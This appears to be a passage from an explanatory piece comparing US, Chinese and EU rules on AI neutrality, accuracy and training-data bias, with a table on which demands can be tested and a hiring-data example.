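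The White House budget office (OMB) issued the guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists it as in force until December 2027. The requirements don't apply to national security systems.

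Companies comply largely by handing over documents. They must supply a usage policy, a description of the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for more, such as the system prompt or the results of tests with paired political prompts. OMB sets no passing score. An agency can cancel a contract if the company refuses to correct a violation.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The measures also require a particular political outlook in what the model produces, because the services must uphold "core socialist values".

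Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets standards for the data used in systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose, but the Article doesn't require it to be objective. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or basic rights. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. General chatbots mostly fall under other rules, including one that requires developers to publish a summary of their training content.

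Some of these demands are much easier to test than others:

| Demand | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| Truthful answers to factual questions (US) | Yes, on questions with known answers |
| Acknowledging uncertainty (US) | Yes, by checking whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time |
| No intentional partisan judgments (US) | Not from the answers alone, because they don't reveal what the developer intended |
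| True and accurate training data (China) | Yes, by checking a random sample of claims against outside records |
| Objective training data (China) | Only after someone defines "objective" |
| Representative data for a stated purpose (EU) | Yes, if reliable figures exist for the people the system will be used on |

It isn't clear that the American rule against intentional partisan judgments covers the kind of lean that Ceron and colleagues measured, because a developer may produce a left-leaning model unintentionally by training it on an ordinary web crawl. If the lean made the model's factual answers wrong, it would still violate the truth-seeking principle.

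The European test is the most straightforward because it depends on a stated purpose. If women make up 40% of the applicants for a type of job but 15% of the records that a hiring program learned from, anyone with both figures can see the mismatch. They can then compare how often the program rejects qualified women and qualified men, provided they can judge who was qualified without simply repeating the employer's past decisions.
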